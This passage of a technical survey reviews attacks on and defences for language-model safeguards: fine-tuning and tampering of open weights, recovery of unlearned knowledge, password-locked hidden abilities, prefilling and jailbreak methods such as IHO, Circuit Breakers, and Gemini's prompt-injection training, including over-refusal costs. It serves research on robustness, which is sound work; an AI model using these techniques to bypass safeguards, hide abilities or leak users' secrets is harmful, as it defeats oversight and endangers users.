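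They repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B that other people had released, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks on all eight refusing models. The success of tampering attacks showed no clear correlation with the success of input attacks across the nine models, but that is too few to settle whether one exists. Fine-tuning also generally failed to beat Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, so an evaluator who treated fine-tuning as the worst case would have underestimated what an attacker using Cascade could do.

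### Does fine-tuning reveal knowledge or teach it?

Fine-tuning on biology papers might restore a model's score by teaching it biology again. If so, the attack would show only that the model can learn.

One of Che and colleagues' attacks makes this explanation unlikely for most of the methods. The attack trained each model for a single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology, and accuracy rose by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearned models. One small update on harmless text can hardly have taught the models the answers to expert questions on other topics. The longer attacks that trained on hazardous papers are harder to interpret, because the papers might contain some of the answers.

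Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the fact is really gone, the weights should be no different, apart from chance, from those the model would have had if the other answer were true. With U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, Y for the right answer and I for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells you about another:

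I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that can't be guessed from each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and have the model unlearn all of them. They then fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts (628) and test it on the remaining fifth (157 per test set). Since the training facts don't help the model guess the tested ones, if accuracy on the tested facts returns, the model must still have had them after unlearning.

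They report the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy of the original model after the same attack

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers), provided that unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. Even when RMU was set so high that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, the attack recovered most of the years the model was supposed to have forgotten.

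The recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 70% and guessing scores 25%, a model that knows nothing would still have a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. The attack would then have restored 81% of the original model's margin over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

The experiment also depends on the training facts not giving away the tested ones. To check this, Deeb and Roger made up random names and birth years and ran the attack on a model that had never seen them. The model's accuracy on the tested facts was at most 31.2%, so it learns very little about them from the attack alone.

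The researchers taught the model the same invented birthdays by fine-tuning, then made it unlearn them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but for the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%, about what a model that had never learned the birthdays would get. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to undo. Testing unlearning on facts added by fine-tuning, a common shortcut, may therefore make a method seem much more effective than it is on knowledge from the original training.

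The attack can also miss hidden knowledge. If a model hid each fact in a separate way, training it to reveal some would not reveal the others. To test this, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide certain birthdays while still giving others. The attack raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. However, they had built the model so that it certainly still held the information, and natural cases may differ. The method also works only for separate facts, because a skill such as programming can't be divided into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

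### Models with a known hidden ability

Testers can also settle the question by hiding an ability on purpose, so that they know it is there. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much of the ability returned. Unlike the trigger in most backdoor tests, the password switches on a useful ability rather than bad behaviour.

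A single good example was often enough to restore most of the model's performance on programming and mathematics, where it writes out a long solution. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Examples from one subject usually restored performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

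The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their real ability, however many examples they saw. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test. If a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could write the examples, fine-tuning on them may not bring it out.

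Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, only a way to mark answers right or wrong. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at mathematics that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. When the locked model produced only random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

The password locks were probably easier to remove than a naturally hidden ability would be to uncover. The researchers added the locks by fine-tuning, and in a small test with toy models, locks built in from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that a real hidden ability might be less prominent inside the model, or depend on context in a more complicated way than a password. So a failed fine-tuning attack, like a failed jailbreak, doesn't prove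 that an ability is absent.

### OpenAI's test before releasing weights

If an attacker can download the weights, it matters much less whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it, because the attacker can do both. Before OpenAI released the weights of GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who has technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

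The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and scores on general tests held up. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer expert questions, some of which were about laboratory procedures with errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions.

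The training greatly changed the results of some biology tests. On a set of long questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have given a perfect safety result. The altered model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three.

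Fine-tuning barely improved the model's performance on cybersecurity tests. The original model never refused in these tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up early or misjudging how long a command would run. After training that gave it access to a browser, the model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of cases. On simulated networks, where it had to chain many steps, it scored 0% without hints.

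OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its internal rules treat a model's abilities as a serious new danger. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High either. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release.

This evidence is much better than a refusal rate but, as with any failed attack, a later attacker could still succeed, and nobody can recall published weights. Here, the training sets were small, the hacking puzzles included no real undiscovered vulnerabilities, and the researchers didn't try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A later attacker could improve on any of these. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio, an outside organisation,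 helped to run further biology tests. On those, the altered model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with a browser.

The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias. The team didn't fine-tune those models to be dangerous, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much dangerous capability GPT-OSS-120B adds. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because several releases could each add only a little but together reach a dangerous level.

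Such tests seem to have been rare. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month before OpenAI's study, found no public evidence that the leading developers of open models rigorously tested them after removing the safeguards. Che and colleagues make the same complaint about Meta's reported tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer who wants to publish weights needs a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed TAR, which applies adversarial training to changes in the weights. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats these steps:

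1. Pick a fine-tuning attack from a training set of attacks and run it on a copy of the model.
2. Measure how safe the attacked copy is.
3. Change the original weights in a direction that would have left the attacked copy safer.
4. In the same update, keep the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

With θ for the weights, the procedure minimises

λ(safety) × average over attacks of L(safety)[attack(θ)] + λ(ability) × L(ability)[θ]

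The two λ values set the balance between resisting attacks and keeping the model useful. Computing an exact gradient through a fine-tuning run would take a lot of compute, so TAR treats the attack as if it added a fixed amount to the weights. BPDA makes a similar approximation by treating rounding as if it did nothing.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of safety loss mattered. When they rewarded the model for raising the attacker's training loss, it learned to make that loss spike for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. This resembles gradient masking, because the defence disrupted the start of the attack but left the weakness in place. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its predictions over many possible next words. This held the attacker back for the whole simulated attack.

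Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which were not used in its training, and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger note that the TAR paper also showed the method to be vulnerable to attacks like LoRA. In Che and colleagues' experiment, TAR was the only method that largely withstood fine-tuning, but its conversation score was 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original model. This resistance is of little use because the model can barely hold a conversation, and a developer could get the same result by filling the weights with noise.

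Some attacks, such as jailbreaks, don't need fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of their threat model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried well-known attacks that don't use fine-tuning on models hardened against fine-tuning. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. A model that resists fine-tuning may therefore still be vulnerable to simpler attacks, and a tester who assumes that fine-tuning is always the strongest attack will miss this.

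### TamperBench

By 2026 there were dozens of defences against tampering, and designers tested them in different ways. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that designers often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. TamperBench runs the same attacks on every model. The main study covered 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with published defences.

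Each model was tested with nine attacks. Two were fine-tuning on harmless examples, six were forms of fine-tuning on harmful examples, and one was an embedding attack. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings, such as different learning rates, because a fine-tuning attack with a badly chosen learning rate can fail even against a model with no defence. Deeb and Roger had found that RepNoise, a defence meant to slow fine-tuning, failed completely once they tried enough settings.

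Hossain and colleagues counted a setting only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Without that limit, the search could produce a model that agrees to every request but has lost most of its knowledge. One setting that maximised harmful answers from Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

For all 21 models, at least one attack brought the average harm score, measured with the StrongREJECT judge, above 0.74 out of 1. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a kind of "jailbreak-tuning", which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests worded like a jailbreak. Smaller experiments on larger models gave similar results, with Llama 3 at 70 billion parameters reaching 0.93.

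A high score doesn't always mean that a safeguard was broken. Mistral-7B-Instruct ended at 0.90 but had started at 0.64, so it was already answering most harmful requests. Each reported score is also the highest from many settings under one judge, which inflates it slightly because the results are noisy. The overall finding still holds, since scores are high throughout and plain harmful fine-tuning with LoRA averaged 0.81.

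The defences made little difference. TAR lowered the worst score on Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the published TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Four of these stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

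Some defences worked against a much weaker attacker, who trained for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned against this attack, cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 for every version of the defences in that comparison. Booster might help a company that lets customers fine-tune its model and screens their data, but someone with a copy of the weights has no reason to use the weak attack.

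The study covers only safeguards that make a model refuse. Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data, so that there is nothing to recover. TamperBench can test models trained this way, but Hossain and colleagues did not test any in this study. OpenAI tried partial filtering, with inconclusive results. It roughly halved some of the biology data for GPT-OSS-120B, and the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability but had not had the same reduction.

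### When tampering matters for a closed model

The success rate of a tampering attack is not an estimate of how often users of a closed model will get harmful answers. Representation rerouting would have looked almost useless to an attacker with the weights but quite strong to one using the five input attacks.

The threat model changes if the company sells fine-tuning as a service. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, a closed model. The company can screen customers' data, but Hossain and colleagues describe ways around this, such as mixing a small share of harmful examples into an innocent-looking set. A tester should attack through the same service, with its screening switched on, because an unrestricted attack on the weights would overstate what a customer can do. If the weights are stolen or leaked, the attacker faces no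 screening, and every result for open models applies.

Tampering can also help a developer whose weights are secure find out how much harm a jailbreak could do. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what an attacker could get from the ordinary version by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. If a model still can't do a dangerous task after strong fine-tuning with good examples, the developer has better evidence of safety than any number of failed prompts would give. If it can, safety depends on the refusals and filters meant to keep users from reaching that ability, so the developer has to test them.

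## Safety fine-tuning and adversarial training under attack

A developer can train a model to withhold a dangerous ability from users who ask for it. In a 2026 comparison, three such defences limited GCG, the gradient attack described earlier, to a success rate of 10% or less on small Llama models. A newer attack, scored by the same judge, succeeded against each defence on more than half of the requests. The defences change different parts of a model's behaviour, and this affects which attacks they stop.

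### Refusal training and the first few tokens

Refusal training usually has two stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and is then rewarded for the kinds of answers people prefer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

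They compared safety-trained models with the base models they came from, which had no safety training. Both versions read the same harmful answers, and at each position the researchers measured how far their predictions for the next token differed:

D = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, and q(v) is the probability that the base model gives to it. D is zero if the two models' probabilities agree exactly. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, D was much higher for the first few tokens of the answer than for later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

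Training can take this shortcut because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5, and the rest of the answer has a probability of 0.5 once that token is in place. If training cuts the first probability to 0.0001 without changing the second, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.25 to 0.00005, so the model looks safe in an ordinary test. But an attacker who can supply the first token still gets the rest half of the time.

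Starting a reply with a refusal is almost enough to make even a base model look safe. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Neither stage of safety training does much to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. In the first stage, the model learns from example answers, and people don't naturally write ones that begin to comply and then refuse. By the second stage, the model already opens with refusals, so it rarely produces a half-finished harmful answer that training could penalise.

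Several attacks exploit this weakness. Prefilling writes the start of the model's answer for it. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued harmfully 42% of the time. GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a compliant opening itself. The weakness may also explain why fine-tuning attacks need so few steps, since these attacks change the model's predictions most for the first tokens.

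Qi and colleagues tried to train Llama 2 to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They fine-tuned it on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its original responses.

| Attack | Success rate, original Llama 2 | Success rate after deeper training |
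|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on two sets of requests | 36.5%; 65.6% | 18.4%; 19.0% |
| Varying how the model samples its words, on two sets | 54.9%; 84.3% | 11.3%; 1.0% |

The model became much more resistant to prefilling, which its new training closely imitated. The results for GCG are harder to interpret, because a compliant opening is a poor target for the attack if the model has learned to break off after one. An attacker who knew about the new training could target a later part of the answer instead.

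Later work extends this idea. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of preference training suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as the standard form, and that this effect lasted well past the opening of the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models with ordinary refusal training already hold some of the information needed to recognise a harmful reply partway through. The researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. Activations at that marker distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones much better than those at the reply's last token, and the difference grew clearer as the reply got longer. A model may therefore have a usable signal that its answer is harmful and still continue.

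### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Refusal training uses examples that people or models have written in advance. Adversarial training generates its examples by attacking the model as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote this for images as one problem inside another:

min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in N(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the allowed version x′ of the input that maximises the model's loss. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower that loss. The target y is the correct label for an image, and can be a refusal for a harmful request to a chatbot. A weak inner search produces a weak defence, as the image defences with masked gradients showed.

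PGD makes adversarial training's inner search for attacks practical on images, but the search takes far more computation on text. At GCG's full budget of 256,000 queries per suffix, finding one suffix for each of 1,000 requests would take 256 million queries, and the suffixes would become outdated as the model changed.

R2D2 is a version of Mistral 7B adversarially trained against GCG. Zou, Phan and colleagues compared it with an ordinary refusal-trained Mistral in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2 and 88.7% against the ordinary model. PAIR succeeded 59.9% and 69.5% of the time, respectively, so most of the protection disappeared when the attacker changed method. The two models also differed in the rest of their training, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

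Two variants avoid searching through text. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe both while reviewing earlier work. Continuous adversarial training runs the embedding attack described earlier inside the training loop, with a limit ε on the size of the shift:

min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, e(x) + δ, y) ]

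The embeddings of the prompt are e(x), and δ is the shift. A second loss, on ordinary tasks, keeps the model useful. Xhonneux and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2024, found that a model trained to resist these shifts could also resist attacks made of real words. It may not resist all of them, since a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request may be much further than ε from the original.

Latent adversarial training shifts the activations at a later layer. Its designers hope to protect against failures that nobody has found yet, including backdoors, by disturbing the internal states that such failures would involve. The training doesn't need an example of the failure, but a shift of limited size may not resemble the one that a future attack produces.

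### How Circuit Breakers redirects activations

Circuit Breakers does not train on attacks. Its designers reasoned that many different jailbreaks lead to the same kind of harmful answer, so a defence could disrupt the activations that produce the answer, whichever jailbreak was used.

Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, it pushes the new activations away from the old ones. On harmless text, it keeps them close:

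L(harmful) = max(0, cosine similarity of the new and old activations)

L(harmless) = distance between the new and old activations

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation were (3, 4) and the new one (4, 3), the similarity would be 0.96, so the loss would still be high. If the new one were (4, −3), both would be zero, and this loss would not move the activation any further. The total loss at first counts only the harmful text, then gradually gives the harmless text more weight until the two count equally.

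The choice of training text matters because a refusal-trained model may refuse before any harmful activations appear. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some examples, leaving only the harmful answers. For Llama 3, they also added refusals to the text whose activations should stay the same, to preserve the model's ability to refuse.

In its developers' tests on Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers cut GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% and prefilling's from 84.9% to 3.3%. Averaged over ten tests, including one with no attack, the rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The defence generalised less well across kinds of harm than across attacks. Training only on examples of cybercrime gave less protection against other harms than training on a broader category of illegal activity.

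The low attack success rates did not hold under stronger attacks. Nasr and colleagues reported 100% success with reinforcement learning, and *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported the same rate with a modified attack on the embeddings.

### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

Those two attacks show that Circuit Breakers can fail, but not how it compares with other defences under the same conditions. Limbach and colleagues make that comparison in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. They designed an attack called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which they hope will become a standard test for language models, as AutoAttack did for image classifiers.

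IHO builds on the inpainting attack described earlier, in which a model that fills gaps in text writes the jailbreak. In that attack, the gap-filling model never changes. IHO retrains it on the target's responses:

1. The attacker model writes about 256 prompts for each of 60 harmful requests. Each prompt is 32 tokens long.
2. The target answers every prompt, and the StrongREJECT judge scores each answer from 0 to 1.
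3. For each request, the program pairs the eight or so best prompts with the same number of the worst. A prompt counts among the best only if its answer scored at least 0.35.
4. Training makes the attacker more likely to write the better prompt of each pair. It stops when the average score of newly written prompts stops rising.
5. The improved attacker writes a new batch, for six cycles in all.

Step 4 uses a method called direct preference optimisation, with the loss

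L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺)) − log(π(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻)) ] )

π is the probability that the attacker now gives to a prompt, and π₀ is the probability it gave before any training. The better prompt is p⁺, the worse one is p⁻, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the attacker becomes twice as likely to write the better prompt and half as likely to write the worse one, the loss falls to 0.626 with the study's β of 0.1.

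The attacker needs only the target's replies, not its weights or probabilities. It also optimises the harmfulness of the whole reply, while GCG optimises for a compliant opening. This may be why it does much better than GCG against Circuit Breakers, which can disrupt an answer after a compliant start.

After training, each attack had 512 attempts at each request and succeeded if any reply scored above 0.8. The last column gives IHO's results on 40 requests not used in its training. Jailbreak-R1 is the attacker model mentioned earlier, trained by reinforcement learning.

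| Target | GCG | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Inpainting | IHO | IHO, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no added defence | 53% | 73% | 72% | 58% | 73% | 80% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 5% | 13% | 32% | 62% | 72% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 0% | 22% | 17% | 55% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 0% | 42% | 12% | 57% | 53% |

Circuit Breakers lowered IHO's success rate from 73% to 62%, or by about a seventh, although someone who tested only with GCG would conclude that it had eliminated jailbreaks. Latent adversarial training lowered IHO's success rate by a quarter.

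Circuit Breakers held up best against GCG, followed by continuous adversarial training and then latent adversarial training. The order was reversed against IHO, but its success rates on the original requests correspond to 37, 34 and 33 successes out of 60, which are too close to rank the defences. The gap was wider on the new requests, where IHO succeeded on 29 of 40 against Circuit Breakers and 18 of 40 against latent adversarial training. Continuous adversarial training did best of the three against inpainting and worst against Jailbreak-R1.

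The paper's text describes all three defended models as Llama 3, but its list of model files gives a version of Llama 2 7B for the one that received continuous adversarial training. If the list is right, the undefended Llama 3 is the wrong baseline for that model's row.

IHO had more practice than the other attacks. Based on the listed settings, six full cycles use about 92,000 replies from the target, or roughly 1,500 per request, before the 512 attempts that count. This doesn't matter to a developer who wants to know whether a determined attacker can succeed, but it weakens the comparison between attacks. The new requests give a fairer comparison, though IHO's earlier cycles had used the same target. On these requests, IHO succeeded on only three more than Jailbreak-R1 against each of the two adversarially trained models. Its lead was much larger against Circuit Breakers, where it succeeded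 on 72% of requests and the next-best attack on 25%.

### How many of the successes were real?

The judge that scored IHO's prompts during training also counted IHO's successes, so the attacker could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Limbach and colleagues checked for this with a second judge, HarmBench, on the 40 new requests.

| Target | Inpainting → IHO, StrongREJECT | Inpainting → IHO, HarmBench |
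|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 25% → 72% | 50% → 60% |
| Latent adversarial training | 23% → 45% | 33% → 53% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 23% → 53% | 28% → 53% |

IHO's improvement over inpainting is about the same under both judges for the two forms of adversarial training. For Circuit Breakers, the improvement is 47 percentage points under StrongREJECT but 10 under the other judge, which suggests that much of it was specific to StrongREJECT.

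The human check supports this. One researcher labelled up to 100 flagged replies for each combination of attack and target, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. Correcting for false positives lowered the success rates, most of all for Circuit Breakers. IHO still did better than inpainting. The check covered Circuit Breakers, a Qwen model and a commercial model, but neither form of adversarial training. The judge's errors may therefore explain why Circuit Breakers ranked last among the three defences, but confirming this would require labelling the other two models' replies. Because there was only one annotator, the study also doesn't measure how often two people would disagree.

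Some high scores come from mild requests. In one example, an attack on a model with latent adversarial training scored 0.89 for an email telling someone they had won a lottery. A fraudster could use the email, but the prompt asked only for an email about a lottery win. Limbach and colleagues suspected a similar effect when they applied IHO's training to PAIR. Against Circuit Breakers, the average score on the original 60 requests rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but fewer requests passed the 0.8 threshold, perhaps because training led the attacker to generate less harmful questions.

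Limbach and colleagues also attacked models protected by filters. When they added a detector that reads both prompts and replies to Circuit Breakers, IHO succeeded on 35% of the original requests and 57% of the new ones. They also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model with an undisclosed filter, using 128 attempts per request. As scored by StrongREJECT, an attacker trained on GLM's own replies succeeded on 85% of requests and one trained only on Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5%, compared with 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1. Attackers did not always transfer this well. Those trained on weakly defended models did poorly against strong defences, and those trained on strong defences did worse than expected against weak ones.

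### What the defences cost

A defence that blocks attacks may also make the model less capable or make it refuse harmless requests. Zou and colleagues measured capability with MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of 10, and with the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. They also counted refusals of ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

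| Defence and model | Conversation score | Knowledge and reasoning | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, Mistral 7B | 7.60 → 6.00 | 65.4 → 61.2 | Not reported |
| Circuit Breakers, Mistral 7B | 7.60 → 7.53 | 65.4 → 65.4 | 2.0% → 3.4% |
| Circuit Breakers, Llama 3 8B | 8.05 → 8.00 | 68.8 → 68.3 | 2.2% → 6.2% |

Circuit Breakers nearly tripled Llama 3's refusals of harmless requests, though capability scores barely changed. A service handling a million such requests a day would refuse 40,000 more of them. Capability tests can easily miss this increase because few of their questions look dangerous enough for a model to refuse.

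The deeper refusal training of Qi and colleagues also slightly lowered the share of comparisons that Llama 2's answers won against those of an older OpenAI model, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which adversarial fine-tuning, including a form of latent adversarial training, slightly but noticeably reduced general performance.

Whether a defence's drawbacks are acceptable depends on the attack the developer expects. Four extra refusals per hundred harmless requests might be acceptable if the defence cuts GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5%, but they are harder to justify if it cuts a capable attacker's success rate only from 73% to 62%. These figures come from different studies with different judges, so the comparison is rough. Limbach and colleagues compare the three defences' success rates under attack but not their drawbacks, so their results can't show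 which offers the best balance.

### Google's adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini

The defences above are mostly research versions of small open models. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind report on adversarial training in Gemini, which the company released to the public. They wanted Gemini to resist prompt injections that steal private information.

In each test, a simulated user mentioned a secret, such as a passport number, and later asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry in which the attacker had planted instructions. An attack succeeded only if Gemini called the right function with the secret filled in correctly. The attacker didn't know the secret or the conversation, so a single injection had to work across many conversations. In every scenario, at least one of three automated attacks produced an injection that worked against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences in more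 than 70% of test conversations. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to create.

The three attacks search in different ways. In Actor-Critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the harmful function call. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise that probability. A version of TAP uses only Gemini's replies and measures how many characters separate each one from the harmful function call.

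To build the training data for Gemini 2.5, the team gave successful injections to another model, which wrote thousands of variations. To get examples of correct behaviour, they added a warning to the prompt telling Gemini not to reveal private information, collected the responses in which the injection failed, and used a second model to select those that still did what the user had asked. They then removed the warning and trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples, followed by reinforcement learning. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function.

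The first retest used old injections. On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts involved tools that the adversarial training had not covered. The team then ran the attacks again, this time optimising them against Gemini 2.5:

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
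| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of about 47%, which is the average fall in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. An attacker who can choose the method would use TAP, which still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario and needed half as many queries as against Gemini 2.0. The researchers write that without the adaptive attacks they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

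Training did help in the email scenario, where even the best attack's success rate fell by almost half. It also stopped nearly all of Beam Search's random-looking injections in both scenarios. But Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many ways besides the adversarial training, and the study doesn't include a version of 2.5 without it. Shi and colleagues suspect that the new model's greater capability made it more vulnerable to attacks in ordinary language, which would hide part of the training's benefit. They also used the same three attack methods for training and testing, so they can't say how well the model would resist a different one.

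The warning made a larger difference than the training. In the calendar scenario with the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. The researchers caution that the warning probably suits this simple test too well. It could also stop a user from deliberately sharing private information with someone they trust.

They found no noticeable loss of general ability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored level with other leading models on a public leaderboard when it was released. This is good evidence that a company can include adversarial training in a competitive model. It doesn't rule out a small loss, because the leaderboard doesn't show how the same model would have scored without the training.

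In earlier tests of eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, attacks optimised against the defended model did at least as well as those developed on the undefended model in 16 of 24 cases. They did worse in the other eight, which Shi and colleagues compare to gradient masking. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and count the more successful one.

### Larger models, more training and longer reasoning

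Evidence so far is mixed on whether models become more robust as they grow, without special defences. Limbach and colleagues attacked two sizes of Qwen 2.5, and most attacks did somewhat worse against the larger one on the original requests. GCG's success rate was 85% with 7 billion parameters and 68% with 32 billion, while IHO's hardly changed, at 87% and 88%. On the new requests, IHO succeeded 97% of the time against the smaller model and 90% against the larger, a difference of three requests.

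Shi and colleagues at Google tested successive versions of Gemini, starting in early 2024, and found that resistance to prompt injection did not improve along with the models' general abilities. Some versions that followed instructions better were easier to attack, because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. A weak model may resist an injection only because it can't carry out the task the injection describes. This isn't evidence of security, and the next version may be able to carry out the task.

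Another option is to use more computation for adversarial training. In the Go experiments described earlier, nine rounds of attack and repair made KataGo harder to attack but did not remove the weakness. This result may not apply to language models, where each round could cover many more kinds of attack than in Go.

A developer can also let the model reason for longer before it answers. Shi and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) as preliminary evidence that deliberate reasoning, combined with greater capability, can improve robustness. Similarly, longer search in Go made the attacks on KataGo less successful but did not stop them.

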